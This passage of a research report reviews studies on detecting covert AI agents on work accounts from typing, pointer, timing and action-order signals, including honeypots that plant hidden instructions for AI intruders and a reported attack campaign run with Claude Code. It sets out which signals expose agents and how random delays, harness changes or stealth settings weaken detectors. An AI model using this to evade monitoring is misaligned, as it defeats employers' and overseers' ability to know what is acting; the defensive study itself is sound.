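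The classifier had to choose one of those eight classes every time. Wang and colleagues didn't test how it would label an agent left out of training, and they say that FP-Agent isn't designed to identify unfamiliar agents as separate classes. They suggest that the gap between people and agents may also hold for other products. This is plausible for any harness that types at 50 keys per second, but an agent with an unusual harness could be labelled as human.

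The same people were probably in both the training and test data. Each student contributed nine or ten sessions, and the paper describes an 80–20 split without mentioning that each student's sessions were kept in the same set. If the split was random, the classifier was trained on sessions from almost every student it was tested on.

This probably didn't raise the scores much, because a difference between 5 and 120 milliseconds hardly depends on who is typing. But it means the test gives little evidence of how well the classifier would judge people it hadn't seen. Only about 110 of the test sessions were human. Even if the classifier had judged all 56 students correctly without having seen them before, it could still misjudge 5% of people like them.

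*Whose Agent Are You?* comes closer to testing a classifier on people who weren't in its training data. Its 30 participants seem to have done one session each, and the researchers held back one session per class in every round of testing, so the classifier was tested on each person after training on the other 29. Using only behavioural features, it correctly classified all 30 people and all 180 sessions from six agents.

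Besides typing and pointing, those features included which pages the visitor had opened. The researchers asked people to complete every page, but four of the six agents skipped the last page in all 30 of their runs, so the classifier could have recognised those agents partly by the missing page. To protect their privacy, the participants used the researchers' laptop, so the human data don't cover the variety of keyboards and trackpads in a real workforce. Even a perfect result on only 30 people is compatible with a false-positive rate of nearly 10%.

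*Keystroke liveness detector*, a model description on the sharing platform Hugging Face, reports lower accuracy on typists who were not in the training data, though it is a weak source. Its detector of forged keystroke timing wrongly rejected 15.2% of the genuine typing samples and accepted 5.1% of the forgeries, despite an AUROC of 0.973. The forgeries were meant to resemble human rhythm, and the agents in FP-Agent did not try to do this, so much of the difference in accuracy may come from the harder task.

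### A detector for hand typing

*HUMANLY* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector on a longer piece of writing. Humanly is a writing platform that records how a document came about, including what the writer typed, pasted or got from the built-in AI assistant. Its typing detector uses keystroke rhythm and editing patterns to estimate whether somebody typed the text by hand. It gives no estimate if there isn't enough timing data.

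The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a service that finds paid participants for studies. They also had OpenAI's Codex agent operate the browser with the GPT-5.5 model, using either a direct prompt or one that asked for human-like behaviour. Both the people and the agent had 20 minutes to answer a question in the style of the TOEFL English exam in 1,000 to 2,000 characters, and could copy and paste. The detector's training data did not include the question's topic. Of the 20 submissions from each group, 17 of the human ones and all of the agent's were usable.

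Zhu and colleagues chose the detector's threshold on separate submissions to keep false accusations rare. They then compared the detector with three language models that classified the activity logs without examples or hints about what to look for.

| Detector | People flagged (of 17) | Agent sessions flagged (of 20) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanly | 0 | 17 | 0.994 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 18 | 0.965 |
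| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 12 | 0.838 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 3 | 0.563 |

Humanly therefore had a false-positive rate of 0% and a true-positive rate of 85%. Its AUROC means it ranked only 2 of the 340 person-agent pairs in the wrong order. A different threshold, chosen in hindsight, would have caught at least 18 of the agent's sessions without flagging any person.

The samples are too small to estimate the false-positive rate precisely. Although none of the 17 people were wrongly flagged, the true rate could be as high as 16%, or about 1,600 people in a workforce of 10,000. The true-positive rate could be from about 62% to 97%. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged one more agent session and one more person than Humanly, which is too small a difference to establish which of them is better. Humanly was clearly faster, taking 2.4 milliseconds per submission compared with 11.5 seconds for Opus, which would matter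 to anyone screening thousands of accounts a day.

A flag from Humanly means that software probably did the typing. Text without a flag may still be AI-written, because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, a writer can copy out an AI's answer by hand, dictate it, or pass it through another device.

They also advise against using the platform for general monitoring or to judge misconduct automatically. Bucknell University reports a similar warning from Kumar, a researcher there who uses typing patterns to look for AI-assisted student work. He doesn't think the method is ready to decide misconduct cases by itself, partly because keyboards and habits differ, and says it needs testing "in the wild".

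### Office workers who look automated

The most important feature in FP-Agent's combined classifier was whether a session contained a paste event. This feature worked in an experiment where people had little reason to paste anything. In an office, people paste order numbers, addresses and standard replies all day, so it would be one of the first features to stop distinguishing them from agents.

Dictation can make a worker's typing data look like an agent's. Pace University's *Accessibility* explains that the speech-to-text tools in Windows and macOS insert words wherever the cursor is, including in emails and web forms. If a tool does this without simulating key presses, the log contains new text but no typing. FP-Agent enters −1 for any feature it can't calculate, so a worker who dictated a form with such a tool would get −1 for every measure of keystroke timing, as Claude does when it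 fills the fields from code. Password managers and browsers that fill in saved addresses can have the same effect.

Text expanders replace a short code with a prepared passage. Depending on the product, they paste it or simulate very fast typing, so a few ordinary key presses may be followed by 200 characters in a fraction of a second.

Remote desktops can distort timing. Keystrokes cross a network and may arrive in bunches, as Browser Use's keystrokes seem to have done in the browser. Pointer positions may also arrive less often, which turns a smooth movement into a series of jumps. The effect would depend on where the employer records the events, since a logger on the worker's device records them before they cross the network. None of the experiments measured these effects.

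Monitoring software also leaves gaps in its records. Grammarly sells a tool that records whether the text in a document was typed or pasted. The company warns in *About Authorship* that the tool can miss keystrokes that come too fast, so it might miss some of an agent's typing. The tool also stores its data on one device. If a writer continues a document on a second computer, the earlier text is labeled "Unknown", even though the same person typed all of it.

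For each of the main signals, there are workers who could produce it honestly:

| In the record | Agents that did this in FP-Agent | Workers who might |
|---|---|---|
| Text without key presses | Claude | People who dictate or use autofill |
| Whole passages pasted | ChatGPT Agent, Atlas, Comet | People who send prepared replies |
| Dozens of keys per second | Browser Use, Skyvern | People who use a text expander |
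| Pointer jumps to its target | All seven | People who use a touchscreen |
| Page jumps to a new position | All seven | People who use Page Down or a table of contents |

Most of these workers will also type and move the pointer normally at some point in the day. An employer could look for positive signs of a person, such as overlapping key presses or curved pointer paths, instead of flagging an account for one machine-like action. This would clear most of the people in the table, but it wouldn't help those who never use a keyboard or mouse in the usual way. It would also clear a hybrid operator.

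### Workers who use assistive technology

A blind worker may control a computer entirely through a keyboard and a screen reader, software that reads the screen aloud. When the worker activates a button, the screen reader may generate a click with no pointer movement before it. Somebody who works by voice may produce neither keystrokes nor pointer movements. *Evaluation Scheme to Analyze Keystroke Dynamics Methods* (2024) gives the example of a blind or hands-free person whose voice assistant enters text automatically, and concludes that typing can't fully meet the requirement that a biometric method work for everyone.

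Not every disability makes a person look like an agent. A hand tremor would probably make typing slower and less even, whereas the agents typed faster and more evenly than people. A worsening tremor could still set off a system that compares workers' typing with their own earlier typing.

There appear to be no published figures for how often any detector of AI agents misclassifies disabled users, and none of the experiments here reports one. The nearest evidence is about CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), from the web standards organisation W3C, argues that CAPTCHAs without an accessible alternative "fail to properly recognize users with disabilities as human". Smashing Magazine's *The Accessibility Problem With Authentication Methods Like CAPTCHA* (2025) cites a survey from 2023 and 2024 in which screen-reader users ranked CAPTCHAs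 as the most problematic thing on the web, ahead of missing image descriptions and screens that change unexpectedly.

Those problems arise because people can't see, hear or solve the puzzle. W3C welcomes tests that run in the background, since the user doesn't have to do anything. A behavioural detector also runs in the background, but if it makes a mistake, a disabled worker might come under suspicion without knowing they had been tested.

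To show that a detector wrongly flags fewer than 1% of screen-reader users, a company would need to test about 300 of them without a single false flag, and most employers don't have that many. A company could instead exempt anyone who reports using assistive software, but workers would then have to disclose a disability to avoid suspicion, and anyone secretly running an agent could claim the same exemption.

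## Experiments on response latency and the order of actions

An agent that typed and moved the pointer exactly like a person would still have to wait for its model to respond between bursts of activity. Researchers have had some success using these pauses to tell one agent from another. There is much less evidence that pauses can separate agents from people, who also stop to read and think.

### What a pause consists of

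Suppose a message reaches an account at 10:00:00 and the account starts to act on it at 10:00:06. The log contains only the six-second total. If an agent is in control, that time covers capturing the screen, sending the picture to the model, waiting for the reply and carrying it out. If a person is in control, it covers noticing the message, reading it and deciding what to do. On a remote desktop, the total also includes network delay in both cases.

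The model's share of the delay depends mostly on how much it writes. *Held While Waiting* (2026) measured how long deployed agents waited and found a fixed delay of 0.9 to 1.2 seconds per call, plus about 19 milliseconds for each token in the reply (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word). A 100-token reply would take about 3 seconds and a 500-token reply about 11. In a separate set of calls, the fixed delay was about 3.5 seconds. Those calls used a different model from a different place on a different date, and the researchers couldn't tell which of these caused the difference. An employer that sees only the total delay can't separate these causes either.

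Longer inputs did not lengthen the wait in that experiment. But *OSWorld-Human* (2025), an earlier study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, found that processing the long input took most of the time in planning calls. The results could differ because some services store the part of a conversation they have already processed. The difference matters for detection because an agent whose waits grew with its input would slow down steadily during a session.

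The harness and the computer it controls also add delay. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard software for running such agents takes 2 to 3 seconds to go from an action to the next screenshot. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview averaged 56 steps and 492 seconds per task, or about 9 seconds per step. With a higher reasoning setting, it averaged 32.5 steps and 268 seconds, which is still about 8 seconds per step.

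They also built a faster system that returns a screenshot within 28 milliseconds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra didn't always benefit, because the screenshot was sometimes taken before the program had responded. In one task it opened a "Save As" window, received a screenshot that didn't show the window, and requested another 5.8 seconds later. A pause can therefore remain in the log even after one source of delay is removed.

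People can react to a simple signal in about a quarter of a second, so they should usually close a pop-up faster than these agents. Agents should be faster when the task involves reading, because a person who reads 240 words a minute needs 25 seconds for a 100-word message. *aCAPTCHA* (2026) describes a test that uses this gap to admit agents and keep people out. Agents took a median of 7.1 seconds per round, while the researchers calculated that a person would need at least 148 seconds. They simulated the human times, so the result shows only that a large gap is plausible.

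An employer might do better to compare each pause with the amount there was to read and write. A simple rule that flags slow or fast accounts would be of little use. A person's pause should grow with the length of a message, whereas an agent's might hardly change. But people skim, and a model that reasons longer before a difficult reply will also pause longer. No one seems to have tested this idea on office records.

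Network delay is easier to measure separately because software can time a signal that the worker's device answers automatically. The delay can also be evidence about people, as in the case of the impostor at Amazon.

### Telling fourteen models apart

In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), mostly at the University of Oxford, tested whether a website could identify which model was controlling a visiting agent. They ran 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, through the same harness, Midscene.js, which shows the model only screenshots. Each model attempted 600 questions on Wikipedia and 450 shopping tasks on Amazon, taken from four existing benchmarks, for a total of nearly 15,000 sessions.

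A script in the page recorded every click, scroll, key press and page change. The researchers turned each session into 41 features, such as the average gap between clicks and the share of clicks that landed on links. They trained XGBoost, the method used in FP-Agent, on half the tasks and tested it on a quarter.

The paper's headline F1 of 0.96 is for one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one of the Wikipedia sets. Macro-F1 over all 14 models was 0.79 and 0.75 on the two Wikipedia sets, and 0.74 and 0.73 on the two Amazon sets. Guessing would give about 0.07, so the result is still strong, but some models were much harder to recognise than others. The lowest F1 was 0.45, for GLM-4.6V-Flash on one of the Amazon sets.

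The features that most influenced the classifier were all measures of timing: the variation in the gaps between events, the average gap between clicks and the time before the first action. A model's ability had little to do with how easily the classifier recognised it. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% of the questions in one Wikipedia set correctly, and the classifier recognised it with an F1 of 0.69. UI-TARS-1.5-7B answered 3% correctly, and the classifier recognised it with an F1 of 0.90.

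The researchers also measured how accuracy grew as the classifier saw more of a session:

| Events seen | Macro-F1, average of the four task sets |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.29 |
| 30 | 0.41 |
| 50 | 0.56 |
| 75 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.72 |
| 150 | 0.74 |
| Whole session | 0.75 |

The early scores probably understate how well a classifier can do with only a few events, because this one was trained on complete sessions. Features such as the total number of clicks mean something different after ten events than after a hundred, so a classifier trained on short sessions might do better. The scores barely improve after 100 events. Some sessions may have ended by then, but the scores would also level off if several models had lasting habits that overlap.

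For an employer, the main limitation is that the experiment included no people. Lugoloobi and colleagues assume that a website's operator has already identified a visitor as an agent and wants to know which model it is. Even a classifier that identified all 14 models perfectly could mistake every office worker for one of them.

One experiment tested whether the classifier could detect an unfamiliar agent by leaving one model out of training at a time. AUROC was above 0.60 for most models. On one of the Wikipedia sets, GPT-5.4 reached 0.84, but Seed-2.0-Lite, which was among the easiest models to identify when included in training, scored 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. A detector that works well on familiar agents may therefore miss a new one.

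### Changing the pace, the instructions or the harness

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested whether random delays between actions could hide the information carried by timing. The original classifier's accuracy fell sharply as the delays grew, but retraining it on delayed sessions restored most of the accuracy on all four task sets.

The retrained classifier recovered partly because random delays lengthen every model's average pause by the same amount. If one model pauses for an average of 4 seconds and another for 7, a random delay of 0 to 5 seconds adds 2.5 seconds to both averages, so they stay 3 seconds apart. The delay makes single pauses less informative, but most of the added variation cancels out over a hundred actions. The classifier also relied more on what the agents did, including where they clicked and how often they pressed keys such as Enter and Tab. The researchers did not test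 a harness that imposes a standard rhythm on every model, which could remove the difference in averages.

They next gave four models the same shopping procedure to try to make them behave alike. Each model was to start with one short search, inspect the results in order, avoid going back to earlier pages, and stop once the best product was in the cart. The classifier's macro-F1 fell from 0.917 to 0.443, but retraining on sessions with the new instructions raised it to 0.955, above the original score. The procedure may have made each model more consistent from session to session, which would help the classifier. A classifier trained on both kinds of session scored 0.889 on the original instructions and 0.910 on the new ones.

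Changing the harness did the most damage. The researchers ran six of the models through Browser Use as well, which gives the model the page's text along with the screenshots. With six models, guessing would give a macro-F1 of about 0.17. These are the ranges over one Wikipedia set and one shopping set:

| Classifier trained on | Tested on Midscene.js | Tested on Browser Use |
|---|---|---|
| Midscene.js | 0.81–0.83 | 0.10–0.16 |
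| Browser Use | 0.10–0.21 | 0.80–0.81 |
| Both | 0.75–0.81 | 0.74–0.78 |

A classifier trained on only one harness failed to identify models in the other. Training on both restored macro-F1 to between 0.74 and 0.81. It is unclear whether a classifier that only distinguishes agents from people would fail as badly, since two harnesses can both differ from people even when they differ greatly from each other.

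Classifiers also did worse on new tasks and websites. A classifier trained on one Wikipedia set scored 0.41 or 0.50 on the other, down from 0.75 or more. Macro-F1 fell below 0.30 when classifiers were moved between Wikipedia and Amazon. Changing the software that runs the model on its server had a smaller effect. In a test with three models and two of these programs, a classifier trained on one program scored 0.83 or 0.84 on the other, so it wasn't just recognising the server software. The researchers did not vary the server's hardware or location, either of which could change the pauses.

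Retraining a detector takes about three seconds of computing, but getting the right examples is harder. A website operator can run popular agents and record them, as these researchers did over about three days, paying $2,890 in fees for the models they did not host themselves. An employer looking for a covert agent doesn't know which model, harness and instructions it uses, and the agent's operator may have written a harness that nobody else has. The employer may therefore have no way to collect the examples needed for retraining.

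### Request timing from people and agents

*Whose Agent Are You?* is more useful on this question because it recorded people as well as agents. Its perfect score came from detailed records of typing, pointing and page visits. The researchers also trained a classifier on request timing alone. A browser sends a request whenever it needs a page, an image or another file, so a server can measure the timing without any script in the page. The classifier used nine timing features, including the average gap between requests, how much the gaps varied, and the time spent on each page.

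The classifier had to choose between ten classes: six agents, people, and three crawlers, which are programs that download web pages automatically. It was right 86% of the time. The agents differed in both pace and typing:

| Agent | Pace | Key presses | F1 from request timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Bursts with long pauses | About 40–70 | 0.95 |
| Claude | Fast and similar in every run | About 40–70 | 0.90 |
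| Gemini | Slow but even | About 40–70 | 0.90 |
| Skyvern | No distinctive pace reported | None | 0.79 |
| Browser Use | Fast, but speed varied between runs | Varied widely | 0.75 |
| AutoGen | Longest gaps between actions | Almost none | 0.72 |

The researchers think AutoGen, Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents, had long gaps because it calls the model for every action. ChatGPT's agent took about 700 seconds in 7 of its 30 runs, far longer than in the others. The researchers suggest it was waiting for confirmation or reasoning for longer.

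People had the lowest F1 of all ten classes, at 0.54. If the classifier missed people about as often as it mistook other visitors for people, it recognised only about 16 of the 30 human sessions. F1 was probably low for people because each human session came from a different person with different habits, whereas each agent's sessions came from the same software. An employer would face the same difficulty, with more people and more varied work. Classification by timing was also poor early in a session, with a macro-F1 of about 0.3 over the first 30 requests.

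The researchers measured how steady an agent's request rate was from run to run using the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. The same measure can describe the gaps between actions within a session. An account that acted exactly every two seconds would score 0, and one that acted at random moments would score about 1. An agent that left nine gaps of a tenth of a second and then paused for ten seconds would score about 2.7.

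That is not distinctive, because a person who types 50 characters at five per second and then thinks for 15 seconds scores about 4. Bursts and pauses are normal in human work, which may help explain why *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* could drop all its measures of them without missing more agents.

*Whose Agent Are You?* warns that timing may change with the task, the network and the version of the agent. It argues that adding artificial delays would take an evader only moderate effort, but leaves testing this to future work.

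### AI intruders on decoy servers

Security researchers have tried to use response time outside the laboratory too. A honeypot is a decoy computer that its owner sets up to attract intruders. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, describe one that the organisation Palisade Research built to find AI agents among the automated attacks that constantly hit computers on the internet. It worked in two steps:

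1. The honeypot showed each visitor a hidden instruction, for example a request in the login message to run the meaningless command `cat8193`. An ordinary attack script would ignore it, while a language model might obey.
2. If a visitor obeyed, the researchers checked how quickly it responded. A person could also follow the instruction, but would need several seconds to read it and type. In their own tests, agents running on GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds.

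Over about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempts, of which 8 passed the first step. One of these had a median response time of 1.7 seconds and probably came from an agent. Another often took more than 10 seconds between commands, which the researchers thought was more like a person. The latest counts on Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* website, which run into December 2025, list 16,629,593 attempts, of which 14 passed the first step and 3 passed both. The 14 came from seven network addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 separate attackers.

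Response time alone was not useful in this setting, because most of the ordinary bots also replied within 1.7 seconds. It helped only after the hidden instruction had ruled out those bots. Nobody confirmed who was behind the 14 sessions, so the counts can't give a true-positive or false-positive rate. The 11 that failed the timing test could have been people, slow agents, or people using an agent.

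A limit of 1.7 seconds would probably miss many newer agents. With the delays measured in *Held While Waiting*, a model that writes only a 30-token command would answer in about 1.5 to 1.8 seconds. If it wrote 200 tokens of reasoning first, it would take more than 5 seconds, and the test would classify it as a person.

The low counts are weak evidence of how common AI intruders are in general. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describe a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. The attackers used Claude Code against about thirty organisations, and agents did 80% to 90% of the work. The report says knowledge of how such agents behave is "almost entirely lacking" and urges operators of existing honeypots to start collecting data on them.

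The newest honeypot research relies on what an agent writes rather than how fast it responds. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) found hidden instructions unreliable against the strongest models, and they warn that such instructions also alert an agent to the trap. They instead built services that require an intruder to provide something informative before getting what it wants. For example, one requires a written change record before it releases a set of passwords and keys. The agent's wording, along with any model name it gave, identified the right model out of 15 in at least 90% of runs on two such traps.

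Pasquini and colleagues used timing to identify an agent's harness, the software that runs the model. A trap can leave a request unanswered and record how long the harness waits before giving up, which is often a fixed setting. It can also show whether the harness runs several tool calls at once or one after another. Combined with other tests, such as whether the harness hides passwords from the model, these timing tests correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of runs. Someone operating a covert agent might slow its replies but not think of these settings. However, ordinary scripts have time limits too, and the study compared agents only with other agents.

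### The order of actions

The commands an agent types can also identify its model family. Pasquini and colleagues describe an earlier study, called Trace, in which a classifier identified the correct family in 98% of sessions from the commands agents typed on a honeypot. The study covered only seven models, each from a different family, and all attempted the same exercise. Again, all the participants were agents.

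Order alone is likely to be weaker evidence in programming work. *AgentCgroup* (2026) recorded coding agents on 144 tasks and found that they typically studied the code, changed it and then checked the result, as a competent programmer would. The time each tool took is not much help either. Reading or editing a file took under half a second on average, and running a command took 4 to 6 seconds. Tests accounted for most of the command time for one of the two models studied, and a test takes just as long when a person starts it. An analyst would learn more from the gaps between tool calls, when the operator is deciding what to do next.

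Some sequences do reflect how an agent plans. *Whose Agent Are You?* suggests that the four agents that always skipped the last page listed the pages first and then worked through the list, while the other two decided step by step. Another page had a button that appeared only when the pointer was over a panel. Of the six agents, only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked it. Differences like these depend on the page's design, and an update to the agent could remove them.

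*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, is the closest thing to a workplace comparison. It compares people and agents on the same 16 tasks, which included analysing data, writing, and designing a company web page. The researchers hired three freelancers with relevant experience for each task and recorded their key presses, pointer actions and screens. The four agent set-ups were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source agent OpenHands with two different models.

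The agents wrote programs for almost everything, even visual design, while the people mostly used graphical interfaces. The agents also finished in 88% to 97% less time. The human recordings averaged 981 actions and the agents' 34, but much of that difference comes from how the researchers counted actions. They split a person's typing into short phrases, whereas an agent could enter a whole file in one action.

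An employer could look for this preference for code. In most companies, it would be unusual for a marketing account to produce its images by running Python scripts. The same activity wouldn't stand out on a programmer's account, and an agent restricted to the mouse and keyboard couldn't do it. The agents in this study ran on models from 2025 or earlier. Aggarwal and colleagues note that the best current models outperform people on a standard test of operating a computer through its screen, so newer agents may have less reason to avoid working that way.

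Wang, Shao and colleagues wanted to understand how the work was done, so they didn't train a detector or estimate how many people a detector would mistake for AI agents. Their freelancers could use AI tools, so some of the human recordings came from hybrid operators. Three people per task is too few to learn how much people's methods vary.

No published study appears to compare tool-call sequences from office workers and AI agents doing the same job. In such a study, both groups could handle the same invoices or customer requests in the same company software for several weeks, while the researchers kept only the logs an employer would normally have. The researchers would need to test the detector on workers, tasks and harnesses absent from its training data. Some accounts should also be shared by a person and a declared agent, since an employer has to distinguish these shared accounts from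 covert agents.

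## Experiments in which the automated side changes

A detector learns from recordings of agents made at a particular time. Its accuracy can later fall because months have passed, because developers have released new versions of agents and browsers, or because people trying to avoid detection have adapted to the detector. A detector can lose accuracy from one of these changes without losing any from the others.

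Dividing the accuracy a detector has lost since training by the number of months, releases or rounds gives its rate of decay in that unit. A round is one turn in which the automated side learns something about the detector and changes in response. Suppose a detector's AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.85 in five months, or 0.02 per month. If one update to the agent's harness caused the whole loss, the rate was 0.10 per release, and the monthly rate won't help predict the next five months.

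| Clock | One unit | Measurements so far |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | A month since training | Code commits over 15 months, network traffic over six months, malware over several years |
| Software releases | A new version of the agent, harness or browser | A few comparisons of one set-up with another, but no loss per release |
| Deliberate adaptation | A round in which the automated side responds | A small mouse experiment with five rounds, and simulated contests on social media data |

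No published study appears to have tracked a detector of AI agents' typing and pointing over time by any of these measures, so nobody knows how many months one would stay accurate in an office. The closest evidence suggests that accuracy falls more in sudden drops when software changes than at a steady monthly rate.

### Fifteen months of code commits

The best calendar measurement for AI agents uses code commits. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They identified the work of five coding agents by the signatures the tools usually leave. Then they removed the signatures and trained detectors on what remained, mainly the length of the message and the size of the change. They tested the detectors on projects that were not used for training.

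Researchers trained a detector only on commits from June 2025 and tested it, without changing it, on every later month up to August 2026. For Copilot, GitHub's own coding agent, AUROC fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, a loss of 0.022 per month. By August 2026 it had risen back to 0.78, so the loss over the full thirteen months was only 0.004 per month.

The dip likely occurred because Copilot used a template line, "Initial plan", less often in its commit messages. The line appeared in 26.3% of its messages in February 2026 but only 8.8% in April, and the share later recovered. Detectors trained on more recent months showed the same dip at the same time, which also suggests that the cause was a change in Copilot's commits rather than the detector's age.

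For Claude Code, AUROC stayed between 0.67 and 0.78 throughout. But at the threshold the researchers fixed in June 2025, the detector never caught more than 9.1% of Claude Code's commits in any later month. Its precision still rose from 2.8% to 32%, because Claude Code's share of all commits grew from 0.3% to 10.8%. An employer watching only precision would have thought the detector was improving.

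Retraining helped with one agent and not the other. These are the results for August 2026, for the original detector and for one trained on every month up to July 2026:

| Agent | Training data | AUROC | Commits caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | June 2025 only | 0.705 | 7.5% | 32% |
| Claude Code | June 2025 to July 2026 | 0.752 | 18.5% | 31% |
| Copilot | June 2025 only | 0.779 | 9.2% | 2.7% |
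| Copilot | June 2025 to July 2026 | 0.768 | 13.8% | 1.6% |

A detector that relied on vocabulary declined more over time and improved more when retrained. Its AUROC for Claude Code fell from 0.733 to 0.631 in thirteen months, and retraining raised it to 0.801.

Detection worsened more with a new product than with a year's delay. When Horikawa and colleagues left Claude Code out of the training data, the detector's AUROC was 0.70. With a threshold chosen on the other agents, it caught 0.5% of Claude Code's commits. The vocabulary detector's AUROC was 0.52, barely better than guessing.

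Commits are a weak signal to begin with. When agents had written 5.9% of all commits, only a third of those the best detector flagged were actually by agents. Detectors of typing start from much higher scores, so their scores can drop further and could decline at quite a different rate.

### Longer records from other fields

Security researchers have measured how several other kinds of detector get worse over time. One kind uses patterns in encrypted traffic to guess which website somebody is visiting through Tor, a network designed to hide this. In *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (2026), the classifier that held up best had an F1 of 0.972 at the start, 0.907 after two months and 0.754 after six. Its F1 fell because the websites had changed, even though nobody was trying to evade it.

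Malware detectors have been studied over much longer periods. Some malware contacts its operators through web addresses generated by a formula, and *DRIFT* (2026) tested three detectors of such addresses on data from 2017 to 2025. The share they missed rose sharply as the gap between training and testing widened. *REPLICANT* (2026) followed detectors of malicious programs for three years and also found a large loss in performance without retraining. However, these figures combine the effects of ordinary change and deliberate evasion, because criminals change their software partly to avoid detection. An employer therefore can't use them to estimate how fast a detector would decay if nobody were trying to evade it.

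The causes are easier to separate in influence campaigns on social media. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) used archives of accounts that Twitter had removed for working on behalf of states. Three detectors, based on the text of the posts, the way they spread, or both, had an average F1 of 0.84 to 0.92 on accounts from the state they were trained on, but 0.52 to 0.55 on another state's accounts. The people running the accounts were not responding to these detectors, so most of what the detectors had learned was particular to one operator.

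A covert agent's operator is also likely to be new to the employer's detector, so this drop is a more relevant warning than any of the monthly rates, even though the detectors judged posts rather than keystrokes.

### A detector of automation software

*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, a July 2026 study from the Technical University of Munich and the company Kontext, tested what happens when a new kind of visitor arrives and when agents' pointer movements look increasingly human. The researchers recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled the Chrome browser through Playwright, a widely used browser automation program. The agent did ten tasks, including filling in a form, logging in, reading Wikipedia pages and dragging items.

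The human data came from a public collection of more than 14,000 sessions in which people solved CAPTCHAs with a mouse. The researchers simulated 5,000 bot sessions, drawing values such as click length and typing speed for each one from distributions meant to represent scripts of three levels of sophistication.

They first trained four detectors to separate people from bots, then gave them the agents. Each detector had to label an agent as one or the other:

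| Two-class detector | Agent sessions passed as human |
|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 39.1% |
| SAINT, a neural network for tables of data | 34.5% |
| Random forest, which averages many decision trees | 30.0% |
| XGBoost | 0% |

Next the researchers added a third class for agents, and the gap disappeared. They tested three types of detector, each on ten random splits of the data. In all 30 runs, the detectors correctly labelled every agent session in the test set and never classified a person or a bot as an agent.

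The researchers conclude that a detector with two classes can't represent three kinds of visitor. A simpler explanation is that only the three-class detectors had agent sessions to learn from, about 700 of them. They acknowledge that a two-class detector would catch agents if its training data labeled them as bots, though it couldn't then tell agents from other bots. XGBoost did work with two classes, but the researchers attribute this to coincidence because it relied on the absence of scrolling and pointer events.

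On this reading, the experiment measured how detectors get worse when automation changes. Detectors trained before a new kind of automation appeared missed between 0% and 39% of it, depending on the method, and training on examples of the new kind fixed the problem. The paper describes the gap as independent of the bot simulation, but the simulated bots helped determine where each detector drew the boundary around people. Real bots could have moved that boundary in either direction, so the exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight.

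The imitation test had five levels, ranging from no imitation, through artificial pointer movements of increasing realism, to replays of movements recorded from people. Besides the 1,025 ordinary sessions, there were 1,274 with some imitation. The three-class detectors recognised all 1,274, although none had been in the training data.

If those 1,274 sessions were independent, the true miss rate would be below about 0.24%. The paper gives a much tighter limit based on 22,990 predictions, but these come from judging the same 2,299 sessions ten times. About 70% of the ordinary sessions also seem to have been in the training data each time.

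Imitating human pointer paths failed because Playwright still delivered the events, and it sent few or none of the small movements and scroll events that a physical mouse produces. The detector was therefore recognising automation software, as the researchers state. Two simple measures of pointer events and clicks were enough to identify every agent with no false alarms. A single measure flagged every person as well as every agent, so only a third of its flags were correct.

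### Testing the Munich result

The people in the study solved a CAPTCHA with a mouse, which involves no typing, scrolling or moving between pages, whereas the agents did all three. A detector could therefore have learned that any session with typing belongs to an agent. To rule this out, the researchers removed every measure related to typing or scrolling, and the detectors still found all the agents.

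That check is inconclusive because pointer movement also depends on the task. Somebody solving a visual puzzle moves the pointer much of the time, while somebody reading an invoice may leave it still for a minute. A low rate of pointer events was one of the main signs of an agent, but the study includes no recordings of office work, so it can't show how many office workers would also have a low rate.

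The missing events are probably a real trait of ordinary browser agents rather than a product of the CAPTCHA data. FP-Agent gives some support for this, because its agents produced no pointer paths when given the same tasks as its students. The perfect scores are much less informative, especially about false alarms.

The study also used only one model and one automation program. The researchers expect other programs that control Chrome through the same interface to leave the same traces, but they know of no study that has compared them. They expect their detector to miss agents that send input in a different way.

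If the researchers are right about the source of the signal, the detector should keep its accuracy when a developer switches to a new model or writes a new prompt. It should lose accuracy when somebody changes how the automation software delivers events, even if only to fix a bug. Many releases might make no difference before one removes the signal completely, so the average loss per release would be a poor guide to the risk. The employer may also not know that a release has happened.

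New versions of AI agents are released often. For *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), researchers sent six agents to websites they had set up to record technical details of each visit, such as the browser's version and settings. During four weeks of visits in January and February 2026, they logged three versions of Browser Use, running on ten builds of Chrome and its open-source counterpart, Chromium. Several of the tools changed noticeably during the four months of the study.

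Their classifier identified the tool behind 99.3% of visits when it had every technical detail. But the training and test visits came from the same four weeks, so this figure doesn't measure how accuracy decays over time. The researchers didn't report how much accuracy a detector lost with each change, which is the number needed for the release clock.

Some changes made agents easier to find. Two of the tools offered a "stealth" setting that made them look more suspicious to CAPTCHA systems that run in the background. The setting altered only some details of the browser, producing combinations that rarely occur in a person's browser. Employers therefore can't assume that attempts to hide agents will always make detection less accurate.

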